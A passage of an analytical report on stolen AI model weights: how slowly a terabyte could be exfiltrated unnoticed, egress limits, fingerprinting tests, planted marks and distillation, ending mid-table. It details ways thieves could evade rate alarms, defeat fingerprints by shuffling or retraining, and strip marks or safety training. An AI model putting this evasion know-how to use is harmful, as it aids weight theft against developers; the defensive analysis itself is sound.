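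AI companies are already hiring from US intelligence agencies, as Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. The article quotes the chief executive of Strider, an intelligence company, who says that foreign states target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. Former intelligence staff may know better than most engineers how to recognize a patient intruder, but they still depend on what their new employer's systems record.

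### Whether a terabyte could leave unnoticed

The size of the files is one of the best reasons to think that a company would notice a theft. To copy one terabyte in 14 days, a thief needs an average speed of about 6.6 megabits per second. The table gives the speeds for the longer dwell times that Mandiant reported, and for a five-terabyte model.

| Time available | Mandiant's figure | Speed for 1 TB (megabits per second) | Data per day for 1 TB | Speed for 5 TB (megabits per second) |
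|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Median, all cases | 6.6 | 71 GB | 33 |
| 122 days | Median, espionage | 0.76 | 8.2 GB | 3.8 |
| 393 days | Average, BRICKSTORM | 0.24 | 2.5 GB | 1.2 |

Compressing the files would reduce all of these figures. The calculation assumes that the thief finds the weights on the first day and copies without interruption. A real intruder has to search first, and so would need to copy faster.

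These speeds are all unremarkable for a large company. On a connection averaging 10,000 megabits per second, the 122-day copy would add less than 0.01% to traffic. An alarm set to detect sudden jumps in traffic would probably not go off.

Much faster large thefts have also gone unnoticed. The British Library lost 440GB in one night, and the CIA may have lost terabytes. These cases show that a large theft does not always attract attention, but neither organisation was monitoring closely, so a company that was looking for such a theft might still notice one.

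An alarm that measures transfer speed is less likely to catch a slow copy, but the total amount of data is the same. Over 30 days, even the 393-day copy would move about 76GB. If one engineer's account normally sends out a few gigabytes a month, a system that adds up the account's traffic could flag the difference. Anthropic has had some success with this general approach. It found several attacks on its customers only by looking across many requests over time, ai.rud.is reports.

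Copying slowly also has drawbacks for the thief. The company has more chances to find the intruder, and the model may be out of date by the time the copy is complete.

### What egress limits and tight access change

An egress limit lets the company set the minimum time that a copy takes, and each extra day is another chance to find the intruder. The effect can be estimated from Mandiant's median time to discovery for espionage, which is 122 days. Suppose that intruders start copying a one-terabyte file on the first day and use the whole limit. If a share π of them is never found, and the rest have the same chance of discovery each day, with that median, the share still undiscovered after t days is π + (1 − π)2^(−t/122).

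| Egress limit (megabits per second) | Days to copy 1 TB | Undiscovered when the copy ends, if all are eventually found | Undiscovered when the copy ends, if half are never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31 | 84% | 92% |
| 1 | 93 | 59% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 309 | 17% | 59% |
| 0.1 | 926 | 0.5% | 50% |

In the third column, thefts that would usually succeed almost always fail under a tight limit. In the last column, the half of thieves who are never found can finish the copy however tight the limit is, though one who needs 926 days gets a model that is two and a half years old. The third column is the more optimistic one because Mandiant's median comes only from discovered cases.

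A limit also makes the thief's traffic easier to see. If the computers holding the weights normally send out a steady 0.5 megabits per second, an extra 0.76 would more than double the total, but the same amount would be hard to notice in a whole company's traffic. This is a good reason to apply the limit to the computers holding the weights, as Thiergart and colleagues propose.

Limiting outgoing data is difficult because a model in use has to send its answers out. A token of English text is about four bytes, so a service that produced a million tokens a second would send out roughly 32 megabits per second of text alone, or one terabyte about every three days. A developer could not limit the whole service to 0.1 megabits per second without shutting it down. It could come much closer to that limit with an unreleased model that only a few hundred employees use, which is also the kind of model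 that the Cipher Brief thinks China would most like to steal.

The limit also has to cover every copy of the weights. Anthropic offers its main models through its own service and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If the limit were looser at one of them, a thief could steal the weights from there.

An egress limit on a network does not stop a person from carrying the files out on a drive, and a terabyte drive fits in a pocket. To detect this kind of theft, the company depends on tight access controls. If hundreds of people and programs open the weights files every day, one more access will not stand out. But if two people must approve every transfer out of the files' usual storage, and there are only five transfers a month, someone can check each one. A thief would then have to deceive or recruit a second person, or get around the approval system, and either attempt could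 leave a trace much rarer than an ordinary login.

The objection that weights are too large to steal unnoticed is therefore strong for a company that has a tight limit on outbound data around every copy of its weights, gives few people access and has staff who investigate exceptions, but weak for one that simply assumes such a large transfer would be noticed. Anthropic says it has both an egress limit and two-person approval, which puts it closer to the first kind. It has not published the limit. A thief would need about a month if the limit were 3 megabits per second, and about two and a half years if it were 0.1.

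## Signs that could reveal stolen model weights

If a company's network alarms miss a theft, the company may still learn of it from what the thief does next. Many other crimes are discovered this way. A thief who takes money leaves the accounts short, and a ransomware gang has to contact its victim to get paid. The theft of bank cards takes longer to discover, because nobody knows about it until someone uses the cards.

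Banks can work out where a thief got card numbers. Suppose a bank has issued a million cards, and 5,000 of them, or 0.5%, were used at a particular petrol station in March. In June, customers report fraud on 200 cards. If the station had nothing to do with it, about one of those 200 should have been used there in March. If 120 were, the thief almost certainly got the numbers at the station, even if its owner never noticed a break-in. The bank can trace the theft because it has a record of every payment and customers complain about payments they did not make.

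Stolen model weights leave no such trail, because the developer has no record of how the thief uses the copy and nobody receives an unexpected bill. The closest equivalent to the petrol station would be a supplier that several AI companies share. But investigators could trace thefts to that supplier only if several of the companies already knew their weights had been stolen.

### When each sign would appear

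Whether a theft of weights is discovered depends largely on the thief's goal. The times in the table are rough estimates because, for most of these signs, there is no public case of the sign revealing stolen weights.

| Sign | When it would appear | Thief likely to leave it |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for payment | Days or weeks after the copying | Extortionist |
| Weights posted online | Within days of the posting | Leaker or activist |
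| Stolen model sold as an online service | Once someone tests the service | Criminal or commercial rival |
| New model built on the stolen weights | After its release, if its weights are public | Commercial rival |
| Text written by an unreleased model | Once someone collects and tests the text | State or criminal who publishes the output |
| Tip from an intelligence agency or defector | Months or years later, or never | State that runs the model privately |

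An extortionist would probably have to send part of the file as proof, which the company could check against the original within minutes. A buyer on a criminal market would want the same proof, so a sale might also expose the theft. A state that gave the model only to its own analysts and hackers would have no reason to produce any of the first four signs.

### Two leaks that became public at once

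Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them. The leak was public from the start, so Meta did not have to detect it.

The Mistral leak took slightly longer to identify. On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. Users noticed that the model did almost as well as GPT-4 on one benchmark and used the same prompt format as Mistral's models. Some guessed that "Miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized", a version compressed to run on weaker computers. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of one of its early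 customers had leaked an old model.

The upload doesn't show when the employee made the copy. Mensch said the main training finished on the day Mistral released another model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, so the employee could have had the file for up to four months before the upload. Mensch also said the leaked copy was watermarked. If a developer gives each customer a differently marked copy, it can trace a leaked file to its source, though Mensch did not say whether Mistral had traced this leak that way.

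In both cases, someone with legitimate access wanted other people to have the model. As with the CIA tools that WikiLeaks published, the owner might never have found out if the person who took the files had kept them private. The leaks are good evidence that a company will quickly hear about weights that someone posts openly, but they provide little evidence about whether it would notice a thief who hides the model's origin.

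Hiding a stolen model may not be difficult. In a 2026 joint investigation with the Select Committee on the CCP, the House Committee on Homeland Security warned that people can adapt and rename a downloaded model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The committees were concerned about Chinese models whose weights are public, but a thief could disguise a stolen model the same way. To recognise it, the developer would need model fingerprinting, which tests whether one model was copied or derived from another.

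### Testing whether two models share weights

The most conclusive tests compare the weights themselves. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for testing whether two models began training from separate sets of random numbers. The method relies on the arbitrary order of a model's hidden units, which are small calculations whose results feed into the next layer. Each layer contains thousands of these units, and swapping two units in the same layer, together with their connections, leaves the model's answers exactly the same.

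Because training starts from random numbers, chance decides which unit ends up doing which job. Unit 5 in one model has no special relationship to unit 5 in a model trained separately. In a copy, unit 5 still resembles unit 5, even if the thief has trained the copy further. The basic test has four steps:

1. Take the same layer from both models and measure how similar each unit's weights in the first are to each unit's weights in the second.
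2. Pair the units so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Calculate how closely the pairing follows the original order. The formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² ÷ (h(h² − 1)), where h is the number of units and dᵢ is the difference between a unit's position and its partner's.
4. Convert ρ into a p-value, the chance of a result at least this strong if the models were independent, and combine the p-values from all layers.

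For an exact copy, every unit's partner is in the same position, so every dᵢ is zero and ρ is 1. If the models are independent, the pairing is random and ρ is close to zero. A random pairing of just ten units has about a 1 in 3.6 million chance of putting them all in the right order.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same architecture, and it correctly identified all 69 related pairs. When they compared Llama 2 with models derived from it, the p-values were below 10⁻³⁰⁷. The test also linked the leaked Miqu model to Llama 2, which fits Mensch's statement that Mistral had built it from Llama 2.

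The test did not falsely indicate copying between two models that Zhu and colleagues trained on the same data from different random starts. They compared the models at four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens, and the p-values from the units' weights ranged from 0.64 to 0.82.

Further training does little to hide a copy from this test. The test still linked Llemma, one of the related models, to Llama 2 after another 750 billion tokens of training, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's original training. A thief would need to spend heavily on computing power to train a copy much further than that, and avoiding the cost of training is one of the main reasons to steal weights.

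But a thief can easily defeat the basic test by shuffling the units after the theft, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second test. In many modern models, each hidden unit receives its input through two sets of weights, and a thief has to shuffle both sets in the same way or the model stops working. The second test pairs the units twice, once for each set, and checks whether the two pairings agree. In a copy, they agree no matter how the thief shuffled the units.

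The second test also works on models with different architectures. It lacks the first test's mathematical guarantee against false alarms, but it behaved as expected on the 141 unrelated pairs. Zhu and colleagues also tried to evade it by retraining each of a model's 32 blocks of hidden units from scratch, one block at a time, and the test still detected the copy.

*SELF* (2025) tested three automated comparisons of this kind, including its own, on 65 models derived from seven base models. With each method set to wrongly match 1% of unrelated models, SELF recognised 97.9% of the related ones, while the other two recognised 88.8% and 62.7%. All three missed a model that contained only a small share of another model's weights.

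A thief would probably also remove the safety training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) tests for copying by comparing the internal patterns behind these refusals. In two models with disabled refusals, similarity to the original fell to about 0.5, compared with less than 0.1 between unrelated models.

All of these methods need the suspect model's weights or its internal calculations. The developer can get the suspect's weights only if the thief publishes them or someone else obtains a copy. Even a perfect weight test couldn't detect a stolen model that stays on a foreign government's private computers.

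### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025, a group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. Alibaba had published Qwen's weights, so the accusation did not involve a break-in. But Huawei said it had trained Pangu from scratch, which makes the dispute a useful test of whether fingerprinting can settle a disagreement about a model's origin.

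*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), HonestAGI's paper, uses a much simpler method than Zhu and colleagues do. Each layer of a language model has four attention matrices, tables of numbers that help determine which earlier words the model draws on. Yoon and colleagues measure how widely the numbers in each matrix are spread, trace how each of the four values changes from the first layer to the last, and calculate how closely the resulting curves for two models match.

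The correlations between Pangu and Qwen were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the 12 models compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues suggest that Huawei "upcycled" Qwen, which means copying parts of an ordinary model to create a mixture-of-experts model, one that uses only some of its parts for each token. As a check, they looked at an older Qwen model that Alibaba had openly upcycled and found that its curves still resembled those of the original model.

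Critics of Huawei also had evidence from its published code. One file contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", as zhangxinyue (2025) reported.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the day after the paper appeared. According to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), the lab said Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips. According to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, Huawei acknowledged using some open-source code, which it said it had licensed and labelled properly. That would explain the copyright line, since a company can reuse another's code without reusing its weights.

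The paper has since disappeared from GitHub. According to zhangxinyue, its unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. Neither fact matters much to the measurement, because anyone can download both models and repeat it.

The bigger problem is that a correlation of 0.927 is hard to interpret, because Yoon and colleagues do not report how often their method would match two independently trained models. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so two models from one developer can match almost as closely as Pangu and Qwen. If similar training alone can produce the higher values, a Huawei team that closely followed Alibaba's published methods could get a high correlation without copying any weights. The curves also have only one point per layer, and two smooth curves with few points can match by chance more easily than thousands of individual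 units can.

The correlation is a good reason to suspect copying, but it doesn't prove it. The second test from Zhu and colleagues would provide stronger evidence because it compares individual units and works across different architectures. That test is possible here only because both companies published their weights.

### Testing a model through its answers

If a thief sells access to a stolen model but keeps the weights private, the developer can still query it. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to identify such a model using the order of the original's training data. Models memorise text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. Developers usually shuffle the data, so a model trained independently should not favour the passages that came late in another model's training.

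The developer takes a large sample of passages from its training data, measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each, and checks whether passages that came later in training tend to get higher probabilities. The correlation is typically only between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. With a correlation of 0.01 and 10,000 passages, the result would be about one standard error above zero, and a result at least that high happens by chance about 16% of the time. With a million passages, it would be ten standard errors above zero, which practically never happens by chance.

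Kuditipudi and colleagues applied the test to more than 40 models that other people had made by further training models from two open families, Pythia and OLMo. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. In the three weakest Pythia results, the further training had also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test still gave a p-value below 10⁻⁴ for an OLMo model that had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens after the tested part of its training, but it needed 256 million tokens of queries.

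The test works best when the service reveals the probability of each token. If the service returns only text, the developer can estimate the probabilities from the answers. The developer must also have kept a record of the order of its training data, which is easier for an AI company to keep than for an outside investigator to reconstruct. A seller might notice millions of unusual queries and block them, but the developer could spread them over many accounts.

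Cheaper tests are less conclusive. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models in four languages for things like a random number between 1 and 100, a favourite colour or an animal. The mix of answers differs from model to model, and collecting 326,047 answers cost less than $35. When Bruckner used them to check whether a service was running a particular model, the test rejected 7.3% of true matches and accepted 7.3% of false ones. A developer that checked 200 unrelated models this way would get about 15 false matches, so it would need a stronger test to follow up. Bruckner did find one supposedly proprietary model whose answers were indistinguishable from those of an open Qwen model.

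Even a more detailed comparison of outputs can wrongly suggest that one model was copied from another. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, gave 32 models 250 unfinished statements and compared the 20 tokens that each model ranked as most likely to come next. The average similarity was 0.48 between models trained separately on identical data, 0.39 between a known base model and models trained further from it, and 0.22 between unrelated models. The first two averages rest on only three pairs each, and the gap between them almost disappears after a correction for shared vocabulary. Still, two companies that train on much the same data can end up with models that look as closely related as a copy and its original.

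Banerjee argues that a developer could easily recognise a stolen model on sale. This is reasonable if the developer already suspects a particular service and tests it thoroughly, but less convincing if the stolen model is one of hundreds sold under different names and nobody has a reason to single it out.

The developer can sometimes test whether text came from a copy of its model without access to the copy. Kuditipudi and colleagues repeated the last part of a model's training with the same data in a different order, then checked whether the text was more probable under the original model than under the retrained versions. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter model, the median p-value was about 0.001, though a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or higher. In their experiments on much smaller models, the test stopped working after the copy was trained further on 1% as many documents as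 in its original training.

Testing whether a particular model wrote a piece of text could expose a state that kept a stolen model private but used it to write propaganda. Finding such text would be alarming if the model had never left the company, but it wouldn't prove theft if the developer sold the model to the public, because any customer could have produced the text.

### Marks planted before a theft

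A developer can also plant a mark in its model to help identify stolen copies. In the simplest version, it trains the model to respond to a secret prompt with a secret reply. If a suspect model gives that reply, the developer knows that the two models are connected. The test requires only a few queries and no access to the suspect model's weights, but the developer has to plant the mark before the theft.

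*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) planted marks in 11 models and then trained them further on ordinary datasets, producing 51 altered versions. Its best method preserved the mark through this training more reliably than earlier methods did. *UTF* (2024) built the secret prompt from tokens that rarely occur in normal text, so ordinary training has little effect on the mark. A version of Llama 2 marked this way still gave the right reply after further training on each of four datasets, the largest with about 200,000 examples.

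These tests are fairly mild compared with what a determined thief could do. Pangu's developers reported training on 13 trillion tokens, far more than any of the datasets used to test the marks. A thief who has the weights can also look for unusual behaviour and try to remove it. Planting many marks would help, because the developer needs only some of them to survive. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) takes this approach, using 16-token prompts with one-token replies, and measures what fraction of the marks survive further training.

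Marks can also spread to models that contain none of the original weights. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) tested this by distilling a marked model into a new student model. The marked model's answers carried the mark only on maths questions. When 50 of the 1,000 training questions were maths problems, the student showed the mark in 57 out of 100 tests, well above the 22 needed to declare a match. It never showed the mark when the training questions included no maths. A developer that found its mark in a rival's model would therefore know that the rival had used the developer's model somehow, but not whether the rival had stolen the weights.

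### Why a similar rival proves little

Distillation makes it much harder to infer theft from the behaviour of a rival's model. A rival that trains its model on millions of another model's answers can reproduce similar skills, style and mistakes without access to the weights.

Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, believe that this happens on a large scale. In a September 2026 warning, they accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They say, for example, that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. The companies allegedly sent their requests through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of intermediaries that hid where the requests came from.

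A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. The warning says the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but does not say that the government directed them.

If the agencies are right, similarity to an American model is weak evidence of stolen weights. Suppose that out of 100 rival models, one uses stolen weights, 30 are distilled (trained on the American model's answers) and 69 are independent. Suppose also that 90% of models with stolen weights, 60% of distilled models and 5% of independent ones look strikingly similar to the American model. About 22 of the 100 would then look strikingly similar, and each of those would have only about a 4% chance of using stolen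 weights.

Even distillation is hard to establish from a model's abilities. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American policy research organisation CNAS, notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones in science, maths and programming than in abstract reasoning. Distillation might produce this pattern, since skills in those subjects may be easier to extract, but so would a company's decision to concentrate on economically useful skills.

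How closely a rival model matches an American one could be a clue that weights were stolen. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that, according to a White House memo of April 2026, distilled copies do not match the full performance of the originals. A rival that suddenly matched an American model at everything would look more suspicious than one that matched it only at programming. But a thief could release a weakened version, and an honest competitor could catch up.

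The developer might also check its own records for signs of distillation. If a rival's model resembles its own and it finds no such signs, theft becomes more likely. But a developer sees only part of the traffic to its models. According to CNAS, requests to Claude through Amazon's cloud service go to Amazon, which promises customers not to share their questions and answers with the model's developer. CNAS also describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A developer could easily miss a distillation campaign and wrongly conclude that someone had stolen its weights, or find one and stop looking for a theft.

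If the rival publishes its weights, the tests from Zhu and colleagues can distinguish between the two explanations. A distilled model counts as independent in these tests because its training began from its own random weights, so a match points to copied weights. The tests would miss a thief who distilled the stolen model into a new one and released only the new one. A mark might survive distillation. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) trained a student model on 40,000 passages from a marked model, and the mark was still detectable in the student's text.

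When a developer can see only a rival model's answers, two marks might help it tell stolen weights from distillation. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a way to mark answers as the model generates them. A student model trained on those answers could pick up the mark, but a thief who copied the weights would not get it. The developer could plant a second mark in the weights, on a subject that customers never ask about. The results in *The Shape of Ownership* suggest that a distilled student would probably not learn this second mark. Finding only the second mark in a suspect model would therefore suggest that the weights were stolen. This combination would need testing, and a thief who noticed the second mark could remove it.

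Distillation is a much less plausible explanation for a match with a model that the company has never released, because outsiders cannot ask that model questions. Such a match would point to stolen weights or to someone with inside access. But a state that had stolen the model would be unlikely to let outsiders test its copy.

### What an intelligence agency might know

When a state runs a stolen model privately, the developer's best chance of finding out may be a tip from another government. An intelligence agency could intercept messages about the theft, break into the computers that store the weights, or recruit someone who works with them. These methods don't depend on the developer's logs, so a tip could arrive long after the developer had deleted them.

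There is some reason to expect the US government to pass on what it learns. According to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*, the April memo said that the government had information about distillation campaigns, and the White House planned to share information with AI companies. The September warning named the companies behind the campaigns and the models each had targeted. But Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already published their own reports of such campaigns, so the warning is not evidence that the agencies can discover what AI companies have missed. Distillation also leaves records on American computers, while using stolen weights in another country would not.

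An intelligence agency that discovers a theft may also choose not to warn the developer. If only a few people in a foreign laboratory know that a model is stolen, a warning could reveal that one of them is a spy, because the thief might notice if the developer changed its security, questioned its staff or told its investors. The agency might also learn more by watching how the thief uses the model.

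Governments have made this trade-off before. During the Second World War, Soviet agents obtained secrets from the American atomic bomb project. In 1949, American codebreakers helped identify one of these agents, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, from intercepted Soviet messages. The messages also pointed to another physicist, Theodore Hall, but the government never charged him, and a trial could have exposed the codebreaking. The United States did not make the programme public until 1995.

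An agency can protect its source by giving only a vague warning, such as telling a developer to assume that a certain model is no longer secret. But the developer might not learn when or how the theft happened, and it might doubt the warning if it found nothing in its own records.

This route works only if an agency learns of the theft and is willing to tell the developer. If an agency had a 30% chance of learning about a theft within two years and would tell the developer half the time, the developer would have a 15% chance of hearing about it this way. Nobody outside the agencies can say whether either figure is realistic.

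Defectors are even less predictable, but a leak becomes much more likely as more people know about the theft. If each person who knows independently has a 0.5% chance per year of telling a foreign government or a journalist, the chance that at least one talks within a year is about 10% with 20 people and about 92% with 500. A state can keep the number small by telling most users that the model is a domestic one, so even a defector who had used it every day might not know it was stolen.

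## What a defender learns when some attacks are never seen

Alarms, fingerprints and intelligence tips each reveal some thefts and miss others. A company might still learn enough from the thefts it discovers to defend itself well. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) provides the best theoretical support for that hope. It proves that a defender who only reacts to past attacks can do almost as well as one who knew the whole system and planned a fixed defence in advance. The proof assumes that the defender sees every attack, so it does not directly cover a company that misses some thefts.

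### Spending where attackers have struck

Barth and colleagues represent a company's systems as a map of points joined by routes. A point is something an attacker can gain, such as control of a web server, and a route is a way of getting from one point to the next. Each point is worth a certain reward to the attacker. The defender has a fixed budget B to divide among the routes. Money spent on a route never closes it completely but makes it more expensive to use:

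attacker's cost of a route = money spent on the route ÷ its attack surface

The attack surface measures how hard a route is to defend. Barth and colleagues compare it to the width of a hallway, since a wider hallway needs more bricks for a wall of the same height. The attacker's profit is the sum of the rewards along the path minus the costs. The game has many rounds, each with four steps:

1. The defender divides the budget.
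2. The attacker, who knows how the defender has divided it, chooses a path.
3. The defender learns which routes the attacker used and how large their attack surfaces are.
4. The attacker pays the costs and collects the rewards.

The defender starts knowing nothing and spends nothing on a route until an attacker has used it. After n attacks on it, a route with attack surface w has a weight of β^(−n/w), with β between 0 and 1. The route's share of the budget is its weight divided by the total weight of all known routes. If β is 0.8 and w is 1, each attack multiplies a route's weight by 1.25. After five attacks on route A and two on route B, A gets 66% of the budget and B gets 34%. A very low β would move almost all the money to the route of the latest attack. Barth and colleagues avoid this by raising β towards 1 over successive rounds, so the defender reacts less and less to any single attack.

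They compare this defender with the best fixed division of the budget. After T rounds, the attacker's average profit per round is higher than it would have been against that fixed defence by at most

B√(ln N ÷ 2T) + B(ln N + m) ÷ T

where N is the number of routes and m is the average of 1/w. With ten routes that each have an attack surface of 1, the gap is at most 67% of the budget after 10 attacks, 14% after 100 and 3.7% after 1,000. This is a worst-case limit, so a real defender may learn faster. It holds for any sequence of attacks, even by an attacker who behaves irrationally.

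A reactive defender can also do better than a planner who misjudges what attackers want. Suppose ten equally exposed routes lead to ten systems, and only one system is worth attacking. A planner who doesn't know which one must spread the defense budget evenly, so the attacker's return is ten times what it would be if the planner had known. A reactive defender learns from the attacks which system is the target. This advantage is smaller for an AI company, which already knows its model weights are a likely target.

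Barth and colleagues explicitly assume that the defender can observe past attacks, for example with an intrusion detection system, and can move money between defences without penalty. They also assume that no single attack is catastrophic. They say that reacting is a poor defence against catastrophic attacks, because the defender gets no later round in which to apply what it learned.

The third step of each round requires the defender to learn the attacker's whole path, not just notice that something is missing. Microsoft knew it had lost a signing key but could not work out how, so it could not have carried out this step.

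Suppose the example also has a route C, with five attacks that nobody notices. The defender gives C none of the budget. If the defender had seen those attacks, A and C would each have received 40% and B 20%. An attacker who always used C would face no defence in any round, but would have faced the whole budget every time under a fixed defence that put all of it on C. The average gap per round between the two defences is 100% of the budget after 10 rounds and still 100% after 10,000, so the guarantee no longer holds.

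A careful attacker could exploit the defender's method by staging easily detected attacks on A to draw money away from C. If the defender could see every attack, the guarantee would hold despite such decoys, because it covers any sequence of attacks.

Missing some attacks does less damage if quiet and noisy attackers use the same routes. The hackers who broke into NXP used leaked and guessed passwords, as ordinary criminals also do, so a company that had tightened its logins after a criminal attack would have made the spies' work harder too. The BRICKSTORM group hid its backdoor on network appliances. A company that learned only from attacks on its laptops and servers would have had little reason to spend money protecting those appliances.

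### Waiting for the attacker to find the weak link

Böhme and Moore (2010) argue in *The Iterated Weakest Link* that it can be rational to leave some weaknesses open until somebody exploits them. In their main example, an asset worth $1 million faces 25 threats, each with its own countermeasure. The attacker uses the cheapest attack still available, provided it is profitable. Each successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The defender knows the price of every countermeasure but only roughly what each attack costs the attacker, and σ is the size of this uncertainty.

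The table compares a defender who must buy all protection at the start with one who can add more after each round.

| σ | Countermeasures, one chance to buy | Rounds with an attack | Countermeasures bought at the start, more chances later | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

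When σ is 1, a defender who can buy countermeasures later starts with fewer and suffers more attacks than a defender with only one chance to buy, but wastes less money. The return on security spending is 52.8% for the defender who can buy later and 31.2% for the other. When σ is 4, a defender with one chance has so little idea where to spend that the best choice is to buy nothing. A defender with later chances buys seven countermeasures and learns from attacks what else is needed.

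After British banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, but criminals cloned British cards and used them at foreign cash machines, or used card details for purchases that didn't require the card itself. The banks had not foreseen how quickly the criminals would switch. Many then gave customers devices to check PINs for online payments too. The banks could respond because card fraud shows up in customers' accounts.

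In the model, waiting benefits the defender only because the defender sees which link the attacker has used. If the defender never notices the attacks, the attacker can use the same link in every round. A defender with σ at 4 who expected attacks in 15.7% of rounds could be attacked in all of them. That defender would have saved money on countermeasures but learned nothing from the attacks.

Such a defender effectively has only one chance to buy protection, and in the model, the best choice in that situation is to buy nothing when uncertainty is high. This may make sense when an attack costs 2.5% of the asset's value, but it would be a strange policy for an asset that a thief can copy in full on the first attempt.

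Two further points in Böhme and Moore's analysis favour spending earlier. When countermeasures require large, unrecoverable investments, moderate uncertainty is a reason to buy more at the start. Rebuilding a data centre's network is closer to this case than to Barth and colleagues' freely movable budget. The model also includes only the defender's own losses. If stolen weights helped someone attack a hospital, the AI company's calculation would leave out the hospital's losses. Böhme and Moore accept that governments may need to correct for such losses.

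A defender can also reduce σ without waiting for an attack. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to security work done while engineers are still building the software. Such early work reduces the defender's uncertainty about weaknesses and raises the attacker's costs.

### A budget based on visible losses

A simpler way to set priorities is to add up past losses and spend in proportion to them, but hidden attacks also distort this method. The inputs in this example and in the calculations that follow are illustrative.

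| | Noisy attacks | Quiet thefts |
|---|---|---|
| Number per year | 10 | 0.1 |
| Share that the company sees | 90% | 5% |
| Loss from each | $1 million | $1 billion |
| Observed loss per year | $9 million | $5 million |
| True loss per year | $10 million | $100 million |

Quiet thefts make up 36% of the observed losses but 91% of the true ones. A company that divided its budget according to observed losses would spend little more than a third of it on preventing quiet thefts. A company that underestimates a threat by this much is unlikely to divide its budget well, although even complete records of losses would be an imperfect guide, because some threats are cheaper to reduce than others.

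The 36% is a long-run average that no real company would see. With 0.1 quiet thefts a year and a 5% chance of seeing each, the company discovers one every 200 years on average. Over a decade, there is a 63% chance of at least one quiet theft, but only a 5% chance that the company sees one. The usual ten-year record therefore shows about 90 noisy attacks and no quiet thefts, and a company that based its budget on that record would spend nothing on defending against quiet thefts.

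In the rare decade when the company discovers a quiet theft, the $1 billion loss far exceeds the roughly $90 million lost to noisy attacks. Quiet thefts then make up 92% of observed losses, almost exactly the right share. A reform based on that share would be a good one, and it is what many people expect after a breach. But on average, the company suffers 19 quiet thefts before the first one it discovers.

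The distortion arises because the company sees 90% of one kind of attack and only 5% of the other. If it saw 5% of both, quiet thefts would still make up 91% of observed losses in the long run, but the company would need much longer to learn this. *Learning on the Edge* (Esposito, van der Hoeven and colleagues, 2022) studies learners who see the outcome of each choice only with some probability ε. The extra loss from having to learn grows roughly as √(T/ε) over T rounds, so a learner who sees 5% of outcomes needs about 20 times as many rounds to reach the same average performance as one who sees them all.

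Esposito and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed number of rounds, no algorithm can learn reliably if the probability of seeing outcomes is below a certain threshold. The threshold falls as the number of rounds grows, which helps a company that filters millions of emails but not one that may suffer a handful of thefts in its lifetime.

A company that knows what share of attacks it sees can divide each observed loss by that share, as in the correction for late reports, and recover the true $10 million and $100 million. But the correction doesn't help when the company has discovered no thefts, which is the usual case, because zero divided by 0.05 is still zero. In the rare decade when the company discovers one theft, the correction gives an estimate of 20 thefts in ten years, which is 20 times the true rate. With so few events, the company needs to estimate the threat from a source other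 than its own losses.

### What a year without an alarm proves

A year in which a company discovers no theft is some evidence that no theft took place. How much depends on d, the detection probability over that year. Let q be the chance of a theft in a given year, estimated before looking at the alarms. If there is at most one theft a year and no false discoveries, the chance that a silent year hid a theft is

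q(1 − d) ÷ (1 − qd)

The numerator is the chance that a theft happens during the year and the company misses it. The denominator is the chance that the company detects no theft that year, whether or not one happened.

The chance of a discovered theft in any year is qd, so the expected wait for the first one is 1 ÷ (qd) years. The table uses q = 20%.

| d | Chance that a silent year hid a theft | Expected wait for the first discovered theft | Average number of thefts missed before it | Chance that ten silent years hid at least one theft |
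|---|---|---|---|---|
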